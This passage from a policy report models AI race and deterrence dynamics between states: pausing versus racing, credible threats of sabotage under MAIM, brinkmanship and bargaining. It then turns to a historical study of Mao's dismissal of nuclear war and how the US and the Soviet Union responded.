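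If trust, meaning the chance that the rival is willing to stop, is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. As trust rises further, it becomes very unlikely that two firms willing to stop will race forever. For one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh use, their formulas put the boundaries between these ranges at about 9% and 17%. The boundaries are this low because an endless race is certain to end in disaster. Tan's endgame resembles the case of no trust.

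Detecting a rival's stop faster does not always encourage firms to stop, because it also reduces the harm to a firm of continuing until its rival has visibly stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with trust at about 8%, faster detection first eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. Detection must then become about four times faster still before firms will stop first and rely on the rival to follow.

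### If holding back makes disaster less likely

In Tan's endgame, waiting only lets the rival decide, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state can still win, and if it does there is no disaster. Suppose that the concerned state is level with its rival and still puts the risk from its own racing at 15%, but thinks the risk from its rival's racing is higher. Suppose also that W = 1 and σ = 0.2, as before, and that C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win, is 3.

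By the model's formula, this state pauses alone if it puts the rival's risk below about 22% and races if it puts it higher. If it puts the rival's risk at 30%, it pauses only if C is above 4.9, compared with 2.16 when the risks are equal. Above 42%, no value of C makes it pause, and a higher C makes racing more attractive. Fear can therefore speed up the race here too, but only when the rival's project looks nearly three times as dangerous as the state's own. In Tan's model, the threshold falls whenever the rival's project looks more dangerous than the state's own.

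In the pacing model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, a leader has more control over the danger because the risk depends on how far the leader runs ahead of safety research. In the model, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. The effective hazard, h, is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing as bad for a firm as the actual, rising risk does.

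The middle range, in which the firms may either race or pace, runs from h = (1 − g)(α − β) to h = (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the safe period is worth more than the lost ground. At h = 0.9, doing this would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster harms firms only through lost profits. They note that firms that also cared about wider harm would find pacing easier.

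A firm that hides its progress for a period L can gain a lead of (1 − g)L. At g = 0.5, hiding progress for a year gives a lead equal to six months of full-speed development. In the middle range of risk, pacing fails if L is too long. Above the upper boundary of that range, pacing can hold however long L is, so secrecy is most harmful when the danger is moderate.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the true h. Suppose instead that one firm puts it at 0.3 and the other at 1.2. The unconcerned firm would race. The concerned firm could still gain by slowing down while it led, because its own technology would be the source of the risk. Slowing down would delay the danger only until its rival caught up. After that, pausing would no longer limit the danger, and the concerned firm would do better to keep pace.

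There is some experimental evidence that position in a race affects choices about safety more than danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and brought faster progress, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The experimenters set the maximum risk at three levels. Players' choices depended on their position in the race, not on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. The cancellation effect cannot explain this, because the setback hit only the player who took the risk. Participants in an experiment are a poor stand-in for a government, but the result gives some reason to doubt that Tan's deposit would restrain a state that was falling behind.

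## Who can restrain whom by threat when only one side fears losing control

Besides pausing or racing, the concerned state can threaten to disable its rival's project, as states would under MAIM. The threat works only if the rival expects the state to carry it out. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that some threats to retaliate are believable without special effort, because carrying them out would serve the threatening state's own interest. The same standard can be applied to threats of sabotage by asking when a state would gain from carrying them out.

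### When a state would carry out its threat

The test below is an illustration, not a published result. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops the rival's project. If nobody interferes, the project has a chance q of ending in loss of control and a chance d of ending in domination by the rival. L and D are what those two outcomes would cost the threatening state, and K is the cost of acting, including the danger of escalation. The state gains by acting if

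p × (qL + dD) > K.

With invented values of p = 0.5, L = 100, D = 40, d = 0.3 and K = 15, a state that puts the chance of loss of control at 20% expects to lose 32 if it does nothing. Sabotage would reduce that loss by 16 on average, which is more than K, so the state acts. A state that puts the chance at 1% expects to lose only 13. Sabotage would reduce that by 6.5, which is less than K, so it does not act. With these values, a state acts only if it puts the chance above 18%.

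The unconcerned state would also act if it thought the chance of domination was above 72.5%. The concerned state's threat is fairly fragile, because if the chance of success fell from 50% to 45%, sabotage would save that state 14.4 and it would no longer act.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, David Abecassis describes war games in which the US and Chinese players often sabotaged each other. Both sides' projects slowed, but he had not seen sabotage halt AI development in any game, though he admits the sample is small. If sabotage only delays a project, p is better understood as the share of the expected loss that the delay prevents. A year's delay is valuable to a concerned state if safety research advances in the meantime, and to a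 trailing state if it can use the year to catch up.

### What the target has to believe

A government that thinks runaway AI is a fantasy can still hold back solely because it sees that its rival is frightened enough to attack. The threat's effect depends on how the threatened government thinks its rival sees the danger.

An unconcerned target is harder to deter, however, because it values its project more. Suppose the target sees a 30% chance of dominating its rival, values that at 40, and would lose 100 in a disaster. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the project is worth 11 to it. At 20%, the project would be worth −8, and only the fear of being overtaken would keep it going. If the unconcerned target is certain that its rival will attempt sabotage, and the attempt has an even chance of success, the project is still worth 5.5. The target therefore continues unless the attempt would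 do more than 5.5 of additional harm. If it thinks there is only an even chance that its rival means the threat, the additional harm has to exceed 16.5, which is three times as much.

MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Abecassis argues that the prospect of a delay would not deter a state that expects to dominate the world, so the threatening state would have to add punishment, which is more likely to escalate. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also note that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it disabled. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that threats can be useful even against a state determined to build. Such a state might choose less dangerous development methods, and would have to spend money protecting itself. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn what it intended.

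An unconcerned government may also see the threat as an attempt to hold it back, because the warning is about a danger it does not believe in and comes from the state that would benefit most from its delay. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND critics' description of threats to sabotage superintelligence projects as "unilateral and coercive", and answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. They argue that such a bid could count as an act of war, and that even a state's allies would have good reason for alarm if it risked losing control. This defence convinces a government only if it accepts that it is seeking dominance or that its AI might escape, and a government that thinks it is running an ordinary industry would accept neither.

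A concerned state weakens its case further if it keeps building. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, considers a China that sabotages American AI projects while expanding its own, and expects the United States to respond by escalating. He adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown. An offer to accept limits is therefore good evidence of fear, but a state that makes no such offer is not necessarily pretending to be afraid. In the race models, a moderately frightened state may build because it expects its rival to build.

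### Four combinations of belief

Threats also depend on which state is ahead, because a state has more reason to fear domination by a rival that leads it. Suppose that a state sees a 60% chance of domination if its rival is in front and a 10% chance if its rival is behind. With the other values unchanged, sabotage would save the threatening state these amounts, which it compares with a cost of 15:

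| Threatening state | Puts loss of control at 20% | Puts loss of control at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard, threatening the frontrunner | 22 | 12.5 |
| Frontrunner, threatening the laggard | 12 | 2.5 |

On these numbers, only a concerned laggard would carry out its threat.

If both states fear losing control, the laggard threatens and the frontrunner has several reasons to listen. It understands the fear, values its own project less, and may already want to slow down. The laggard's threat is fairly robust because the laggard also fears domination, and would act even if it put the chance of losing control as low as 6%. But each state may think its own precautions are adequate, and the frontrunner would then exempt itself from the rule it wants for everyone else. Shared fear can also be dangerous in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes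 a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first.

If neither side fears losing control, the only fear left is of domination. The laggard can still restrain the frontrunner by threat, but only if the laggard is nearly certain that superintelligence would be decisive. Governments may not be that certain. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a severe strategic disadvantage approaching. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI would not let one state safely invade another whose nuclear forces were properly prepared. A government that accepted his argument would have less reason to race or make threats.

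Preventive war is probably least likely in this combination. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. But neither government would threaten a project that was likely to escape control and unlikely to give its owner dominance, because neither would see anything wrong with it.

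If only the frontrunner fears losing control, the states resemble the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner would like to restrain the laggard, but its threat is weak while the laggard is far behind. The threat becomes credible if the frontrunner puts the chance that the laggard will lose control above 26%, or if its shrinking lead makes it put its chance of being dominated above 25%. Pausing lets the laggard catch up, which makes the frontrunner's threat more credible. Meanwhile, a laggard that fears domination may be threatening the frontrunner, and the frontrunner's pause would ease that fear.

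A frontrunner that fears losing control might do better with rewards than threats. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller discusses joint development and technology exchanges, and finds that these incentives work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. The laggard might accept the reward without believing in the danger.

If only the laggard is concerned, its two reasons to act reinforce each other. The frontrunner may attribute the threat to envy and still be deterred, because it would lose its project whatever the attacker's motive. But the frontrunner can protect its project, and if the chance of successful sabotage fell below 34%, the laggard would no longer gain by acting. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the most violent threats, which would be dangerously unstable. The frontrunner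 may also think the laggard is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that the United States could wrongly dismiss a serious one.

Delaney estimates how likely Chinese threats are to work if the United States is ahead in AI. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, whether or not the Americans controlled it. Given that expectation, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how much the threat depends on China expecting to lose its power. Delaney doubts that China would necessarily expect this, because influential people there seem more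 sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. He also notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, might have more reason than China to make threats.

### Brinkmanship

In these calculations a state either attacks or does not. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling analysed threats to raise the risk of war. A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, since the government making it would be destroyed too. But that government can make an unintended war more likely, for example by putting forces on alert, and leave the other side to decide whether to back down. Schelling described such a crisis as a competition in taking risks. The political scientist Robert Powell later built formal models of it in which neither side knows exactly how much risk the other will accept.

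A state has an advantage in this contest if its rival thinks it does not fear disaster. Suppose each state would lose 10 by backing down. A state that thinks it would lose 100 in a war should accept at most a 10% risk of war to avoid backing down, while a state that thinks it would lose 50 should accept up to 20%. If both know this, the more fearful state backs down early. Leaders therefore have a reason to feign indifference to disaster, as some of Mao Zedong's contemporaries suspected he did when he spoke lightly of nuclear war.

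An unconcerned state can gain a similar advantage in an AI race. The concerned state sees the danger as growing while both sides build, so it feels pressure to make an offer, and the unconcerned state can wait for one. The unconcerned state could ask for trade concessions or advanced chips in exchange for slowing down. A government that shared the fear might hide it to get better terms.

But that advantage disappears if the concerned state can threaten something that its rival does fear, such as war, which would harm both states whatever they believe about runaway AI. Suppose the two states are in a crisis over the unconcerned state's project, and each would lose 100 in a war. With the values used for the first test, the unconcerned state would lose 11 by giving up its project, so it should accept at most an 11% risk of war. The concerned state expects to lose 32 if the project goes ahead,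 so it should accept a risk of up to 32%. The concerned state is more determined because its fear gives it more to lose by giving way.

A state that gives way over a dangerous AI project still faces the danger from that project. This is an important difference from nuclear crises, in which a state that holds its fire can expect to survive.

The concerned state can lose this advantage if it fears war much more than its rival does. If it put its loss from war at 400, it should accept only an 8% risk and would have to give way first. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The target can also raise the risk. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear state can respond to any sufficiently serious threat by creating nuclear risk of its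 own.

Concerned states also need time for brinkmanship. Delaney expects a state making threats to begin with small steps, which would show its rival that it was serious and leave room for negotiation. If superintelligence could follow within days of the first visible sign, the concerned state would not have time for small steps and would have to choose between a large attack and none.

### Bargaining between governments that disagree

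In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight at all. War is costly for both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer. He argued that rational governments fail to reach one mainly for two reasons: each has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to mislead the other about it, and neither can be sure that a settlement will last.

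Disagreement about the danger of AI does not by itself rule out a settlement, and may even make one easier. In the example, the unconcerned state's project is worth 11 to it, and its rival expects to lose 32 from it. If the unconcerned state stopped in exchange for any payment between those figures, both would be better off by their own estimates. A credible threat of sabotage lowers the payment the builder would accept, because it then expects to keep only 5.5 if it refuses, before counting any other damage. The concerned state would still pay up to 31 to avoid having to attack. If the two governments agreed that the danger was 20%, they would have less to bargain over, because the builder would already have reason to stop.

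Both of Fearon's obstacles could prevent the deal. The builder gains by exaggerating how much it values the project, and the concerned state gains by exaggerating how far it would go to stop the project. Neither can easily prove its claim. The payment might also encourage other states to start dangerous projects in order to sell them.

Lasting commitments are harder still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if it had the AI to overpower them. The proposal is to reassure rivals just enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Delaney recognizes that a state with overwhelming power could ignore its earlier promises, since nobody could enforce them.

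Reassurance lowers only d, the chance of domination, and leaves q, the chance of losing control, unchanged. In the first example, if a concerned state's estimate of d falls from 30% to 10%, sabotage saves it only 12, so it no longer attacks. A state that puts the chance of losing control above 30% would attack even if it were certain that its rival would never try to dominate it. Reassuring that state would require evidence about the project's safety.

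Disagreement between rivals about who would win a fight is more dangerous than disagreement about what they would be fighting over. If both governments expect to win, each may reject a settlement that the other thinks generous. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this more likely. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, tests are often inaccurate, and a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

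Political scientists disagree about whether such mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that it cannot, because each government should treat the other's willingness to fight as a sign that the other knows something. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this result depends on assumptions about how wars begin, and that mutual optimism can cause war in a standard bargaining model. Their reply seems to fit sabotage better, since one government can start it without the other's consent.

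The argument about private information applies less well to beliefs about loss of control. Some of the evidence is secret, such as a laboratory's records of its own systems misbehaving, and sharing it might reduce the disagreement. But experts who read the same published research still disagree widely, so a government could share its secret evidence and find that its rival drew the opposite conclusion from it. The two would then have to agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The example suggests this is possible if each can see what the other will give up or risk.

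### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Several objections to MAIM become more serious when the two governments have different beliefs.

To threaten a project, a state must be able to detect it. AI Frontiers published the most detailed argument that states often could not. Spies can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much and are harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers by releasing a powerful model. A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or mistake a large commercial project for one and attack it. Two governments with the same evidence may also differ over which error they would rather risk. A government that expects a missed project to kill everyone will accept many more false alarms than one that expects to lose some influence.

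Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections, which they expect states to accept because of the threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to discover secret work before it could punish it. The state would have to threaten something else to force inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also objects that security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and disable the work.

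Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line, a threshold that would trigger an attack, because AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one threshold, the start of a fully automated intelligence recursion. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

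That reply is persuasive about precision, but both sides in the infrastructure example know roughly what kind of act would provoke a response, since everyone regards wrecking a country's power supply as hostile. An unconcerned government may have no such intuition about automated AI research and could cross the line without noticing. Its officials might see the research as a sensible way to save money. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals keep talking about what alarms them, and that they could use early, limited escalation to make their concerns clear if talks failed. Talks seem more important when the rivals' beliefs differ, because the target of limited, anonymous sabotage would not learn from it which activity had caused offence.

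The last objection is that MAIM would itself make war more likely. Mazarr and his colleagues foresee "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rational states would escalate anyway unless they cooperated, and that agreed steps and inspections would make the danger more manageable. Their answer depends on both governments already seeing superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states will recognise the danger with enough confidence to act, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect security analysts in both countries to be well aware of it. If both governments are complacent, a doctrine of sabotage would create a new danger of war, though it might also be the only thing that made either of them cautious.

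Mazarr prefers mutual promises not to attack, combined with better intelligence and a society that can withstand AI accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also make the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience discourages sabotage by making it less likely to work. In the first example, a concerned state's threat is not credible once sabotage has less than a 47% chance of success, so resilience protects an unconcerned state's project just as well as a careful state's.

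Advice on what to tell a rival conflicts in a similar way. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military power of advanced AI, because an insecure rival might attack. Delaney suggests that Americans who prefer MAIM to an American race should make China more aware of and more concerned about the risks of racing to superintelligence.

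## Mao's dismissal of nuclear war and how rival powers responded

Mao Zedong, who ruled China from 1949 to 1976, told allies, visitors and his own people not to be afraid of nuclear war. American and Soviet leaders feared it greatly. Some of Mao's contemporaries suspected his indifference was a pose. Documents released since then show fairly clearly how his rivals reacted, but his private beliefs are harder to establish.

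### What Mao said

In August 1946, the American journalist Anna Louise Strong interviewed Mao at Yan'an, the Communists' base in north-west China. The Communists were fighting a civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had American help, and the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan a year earlier. In the *Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong* (1946), Mao called the atom bomb a paper tiger that American reactionaries used to frighten people. He accepted that it was "a weapon of mass slaughter", but said that the people decide the outcome of a war, not one or two new weapons.

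Mao went further in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Nationalist-held islands off the Chinese coast. He told the Finnish ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the whole earth, it would hardly matter to the universe. That month he also authorised a full-scale effort to build a Chinese bomb, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a history of American policy towards that effort.

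Mao made his best-known statement about nuclear war on 18 November 1957, at a meeting of Communist parties in Moscow. The Soviet Union had just launched the first two satellites, and Mao argued that the socialist countries were now so strong that war was unlikely. At worst, he said, a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half, but imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover. He said he had argued about this with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who was more pessimistic.

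Several texts of the speech exist. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) comes from a Soviet archive and records the interpreter's Russian version, which the historian Sergey Radchenko translated into English. *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957) is a Chinese text that Mao edited himself, and it differs from the Soviet record most in tone.

| Subject | Soviet transcript | Text edited by Mao |
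|---|---|---|
| Possible deaths | A third of mankind, probably more, or half | A third, or perhaps half |
| Comment on the deaths | Very frightening, but not that bad even if half died | None, but China wants peace |
| Opponent in the argument | Nehru | "A foreign statesman" |
| Time to recover | Fifty to a hundred years | A number of years |
| Living in daily fear of war | Does China no harm | No help if war comes |

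The Soviet transcript and the Chinese text both contain the claim that shocked people, that half of mankind would survive a nuclear war to live under socialism, so Mao's enemies did not invent it. Neither text is a reliable guide to his exact words. The Soviet transcript has obvious slips. For example, it gives a Chinese advance at the end of the Korean War as 311 kilometres, while the Chinese text gives 21. Mao had a motive to soften what he had said, and the extract in his official *Selected Works*, *All Reactionaries Are Paper Tigers* (1957), begins after the passage on nuclear war.

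### The Soviet reaction and the end of Soviet help

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recalled in his memoirs that the Moscow audience listened to this passage in silence. According to him, Antonín Novotný of Czechoslovakia complained afterwards that China could lose 300 million people and carry on, but his own country had only twelve million people. Khrushchev dictated his memoirs about a decade later, after he had fallen from power and quarrelled bitterly with Mao, so he is not an impartial witness. The transcript partly supports his account, since it records laughter at Mao's jokes about the French army and the American space programme but no reaction to his figures for the dead.

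The speech did not end the alliance at once. The Soviet government had agreed a month earlier to give China a sample atomic bomb, and it kept helping with China's nuclear programme for nineteen months after the speech.

Mao's conduct in the Taiwan Strait may have worried his allies more. On 23 August 1958, China began shelling Quemoy, an island held by the Nationalists. Khrushchev had left Beijing three weeks earlier without hearing of the plan. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, flew to Beijing in September and later claimed that Mao had proposed luring American troops deep into China so that the Soviet Union could destroy them with nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have denied this.

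Mao had started a crisis that risked war with a nuclear power, but he was careful to limit it once it began. He ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships escorting Nationalist supply convoys, and his government offered talks with Washington within two weeks. In October he reduced the shelling to every other day. He admitted to colleagues that he had not expected a few shells to provoke such a strong reaction.

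In June 1959, the Soviet leadership told China that it would not deliver the sample bomb, citing its negotiations with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. By then the allies had also quarrelled over Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a naval radio station in China, and over Khrushchev's wish for better relations with Washington. Mao's talk about nuclear war was probably one of several causes of the break, since it gave Khrushchev reason to doubt that China could be trusted with the bomb. Burr and Richelson note that the Soviet Union had also delivered none of the key components for a plutonium plant it was helping China plan. Chinese engineers continued without Soviet help.

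### The test ban

In an open letter published on 14 July 1963, the Soviet leadership used Mao's words against him, accusing Chinese leaders of being willing to sacrifice hundreds of millions of people and pointing out that a nuclear bomb does not distinguish between classes. On the same day, the American envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow to negotiate a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

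President John F. Kennedy had told his National Security Council in January that his main purpose in the test ban negotiations was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He now instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme himself, or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. According to the American record that Burr and Richelson cite, he said that China would become "more restrained" if it had nuclear weapons, and that whoever lacked them "shouted the loudest".

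Khrushchev's government had just condemned Mao for recklessness, but in private Khrushchev treated that recklessness as a symptom of weakness. He may have been sincere, but he also had political reasons to avoid the subject. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off talks in Moscow, and a Soviet leader could hardly plot with the United States against another Communist government. China rejected the test ban treaty as a fraud. Signing it would have made China's first nuclear test much harder.

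### American plans for an attack, 1963–64

Kennedy's stated reasons for alarm were mostly about power. He expected China to be America's main opponent from the late 1960s, and he thought a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. Mao's reputation made it easier to argue for action. Specialists at the CIA and the State Department thought Soviet leaders were much more responsible about nuclear escalation than the Chinese. Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to the president, wrote in October 1963 of the "madness" of Mao and said destroying China's nuclear facilities would be technically easy.

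American officials studied many ways of doing so. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed sabotage, a blockade, invasion by the Nationalists, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. At a White House meeting in June, somebody suggested an "accidental drop" on the nuclear sites. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, noted the suggestion in his diary. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) showed that it is missing from the State Department's published record of the meeting. In September, Chiang Kai-shek's son proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air raids.

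McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk. Burr and Richelson dispute this, citing declassified documents that show contingency planning, a joint study group with the Nationalists, and Bundy himself approaching the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about China in May 1963.

The Joint Chiefs doubted that threats or force would achieve much. General Curtis LeMay, writing for them, warned that China might ignore a test ban it had been coerced into signing, and thought that attacks were realistic only with Soviet approval. Mao's defiance may have given him some freedom to act, because American officers did not expect coercion to keep working on him.

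Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, made the fullest case against attacking China's nuclear plants. He judged from China's past actions that its military policy was prudent. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this basic asymmetry. In a second study, finished in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, might provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases, and would probably lead China to rebuild its plants underground.

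The Diplomat's title overstates Johnson's influence. Burr and Richelson found that he impressed Secretary of State Dean Rusk, but they could not establish whether President Lyndon Johnson saw the second study in full. The president faced an election and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. On 15 September 1964, his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and he agreed. They still wanted to ask the Soviet government about joint action. Ten days later, Bundy raised the idea with Dobrynin again. The ambassador blamed the split with China on Mao's "personal megalomania" but said that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either superpower.

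The American officials who took the danger from Mao most seriously tended to favour action against China, while those who thought him cautious saw little reason for it. The more others believed his pose of indifference to nuclear war, the more likely an attack on China became.

A raid might also have failed because American intelligence was wrong about the programme. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, which they thought Baotou was producing. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which was already working when Robert Johnson wrote that China might be unable to finish it. China tested the bomb on 16 October 1964 and pledged the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

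### The Soviet threat of 1969

In 1969, Mao faced a nuclear threat from the Soviet Union, his former ally. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao meant the ambush to deter a Soviet attack, but that Soviet leaders saw it as aggression. The Soviets offered talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons, particularly against China's nuclear sites.

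Chinese leaders ignored the hints at first. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on those sites, and Soviet officials made similar enquiries elsewhere. On 27 August, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told journalists about them. Gerson thinks this news persuaded Beijing that the threat was real, since a government would be unlikely to consult others about an attack it did not intend. When the Soviet government proposed talks again a few weeks later, China agreed.

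The fear then grew beyond what Soviet leaders seem to have wanted. Mao and others came to believe, on little evidence, that the planned talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By the middle of October, Mao and the rest of the central leadership had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Talks opened that month and ended the crisis, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that a conclusive settlement took more than a decade longer. It is still uncertain whether the Soviet government ever meant to attack.

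American officials had worried about the same escalation. In a conversation recorded by the National Security Archive, the State Department's John Holdridge warned a Soviet diplomat that a junior lieutenant's mistake could start a wider war. The United States was now urging restraint, though it had considered attacking the same programme five years earlier.

### Did Mao mean it?

There is some evidence that Mao believed what he said about nuclear war. He said much the same to Nehru in private and to allied leaders in a closed meeting, where he had little to gain by frightening Americans. In 1969, according to Gerson, China relied mainly on its huge population and its readiness for a long conventional war to deter a nuclear attack, which is consistent with what Mao told Strong about people and weapons. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), by M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros,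 traces China's small arsenal partly to the beliefs of Mao and Deng, who thought nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting coercion but of little use for fighting wars. When Mao died, China had about 200 warheads by the usual outside estimates, while each superpower had more than 20,000.

Mao also used the phrase to raise morale. In Moscow he admitted that he too had been worried in 1946, and explained his rule of despising the enemy as a whole while taking him seriously in each particular fight. He compared this to a banquet, which a guest is confident of finishing but can only eat one mouthful at a time. China Daily's *China is where I wanted to stay forever* (2021) says his remarks to Strong rallied the Communist side in the civil war. On 4 November 1958, soon after the shelling of Quemoy had died down, Peking Review (1958) published a collection of his sayings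 on paper tigers. A poster of about 1968, *The atom bomb is a paper tiger*, repeated the phrase about four years after China got the bomb.

Other evidence suggests that Mao dismissed nuclear war as a bargaining tactic. In the Moscow speech, he claimed that Britain and France had abandoned their attack on Egypt in 1956 because the Soviet Union had spoken a few words, and that the United States had dropped plans against Syria for similar reasons. If he believed this, he had reason to speak boldly. But his audience was mostly Communist, so he may have been urging Soviet leaders to stand up to the West more than trying to intimidate the West himself.

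John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), connect Mao's decision to build a bomb with American nuclear threats. Mao told the Politburo in 1956 that China needed one if it did not want to be bullied. The title of Zhang Shu Guang's 1999 essay, *Between "Paper" and "Real Tigers"*, describes his position well. He probably believed that nuclear weapons could not conquer China, but he could believe this and still take great care to prevent a nuclear attack on it. Burr and Richelson conclude that the American officials who expected a nuclear China to be cautious judged far better than Kennedy and Bundy did.

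### Differences between nuclear war and losing control of AI

Mao's talk did limited harm because a nuclear war requires somebody to decide to fire. Accidents and false alarms can make that decision more likely, as the alert of October 1969 may have done, but a leader who talks carelessly can still choose not to fire. Losing control of an AI requires no such decision, because the danger comes from building and running the system. A government that sincerely dismisses the danger may therefore cause a disaster while doing what it regards as ordinary work. Even a government that privately feared losing control could cause one if its engineers made a mistake.

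China's conduct was also easier to observe than an AI laboratory's would be. Robert Johnson could see that Chinese forces had avoided fighting the United States when they could, and he discounted the speeches. A foreign official would find it much harder to see whether a laboratory had tested a system properly before giving it more freedom.

The 1969 crisis gives some support to the idea that threats can sway a leader who claims not to fear disaster, although Mao was responding to the prospect of a deliberate attack on his own government.

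American restraint toward China in 1964 applies least well to AI. Johnson's argument assumed that the United States would remain far stronger than a China with a few bombs. An official who expected a rival's superintelligence to overturn the balance of power could agree with Johnson about China and still recommend an attack.

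## What Chinese leaders and experts say and do about losing control of AI

China's leaders have publicly warned about losing control of AI more and more often since 2023. It is hard to tell how much these warnings mean, partly because they come from officials and scientists with different jobs and audiences, and partly because the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is vague. *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing. It gives two senses: a thing stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. A chatbot that insults a customer would fit the first sense, but not the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues.

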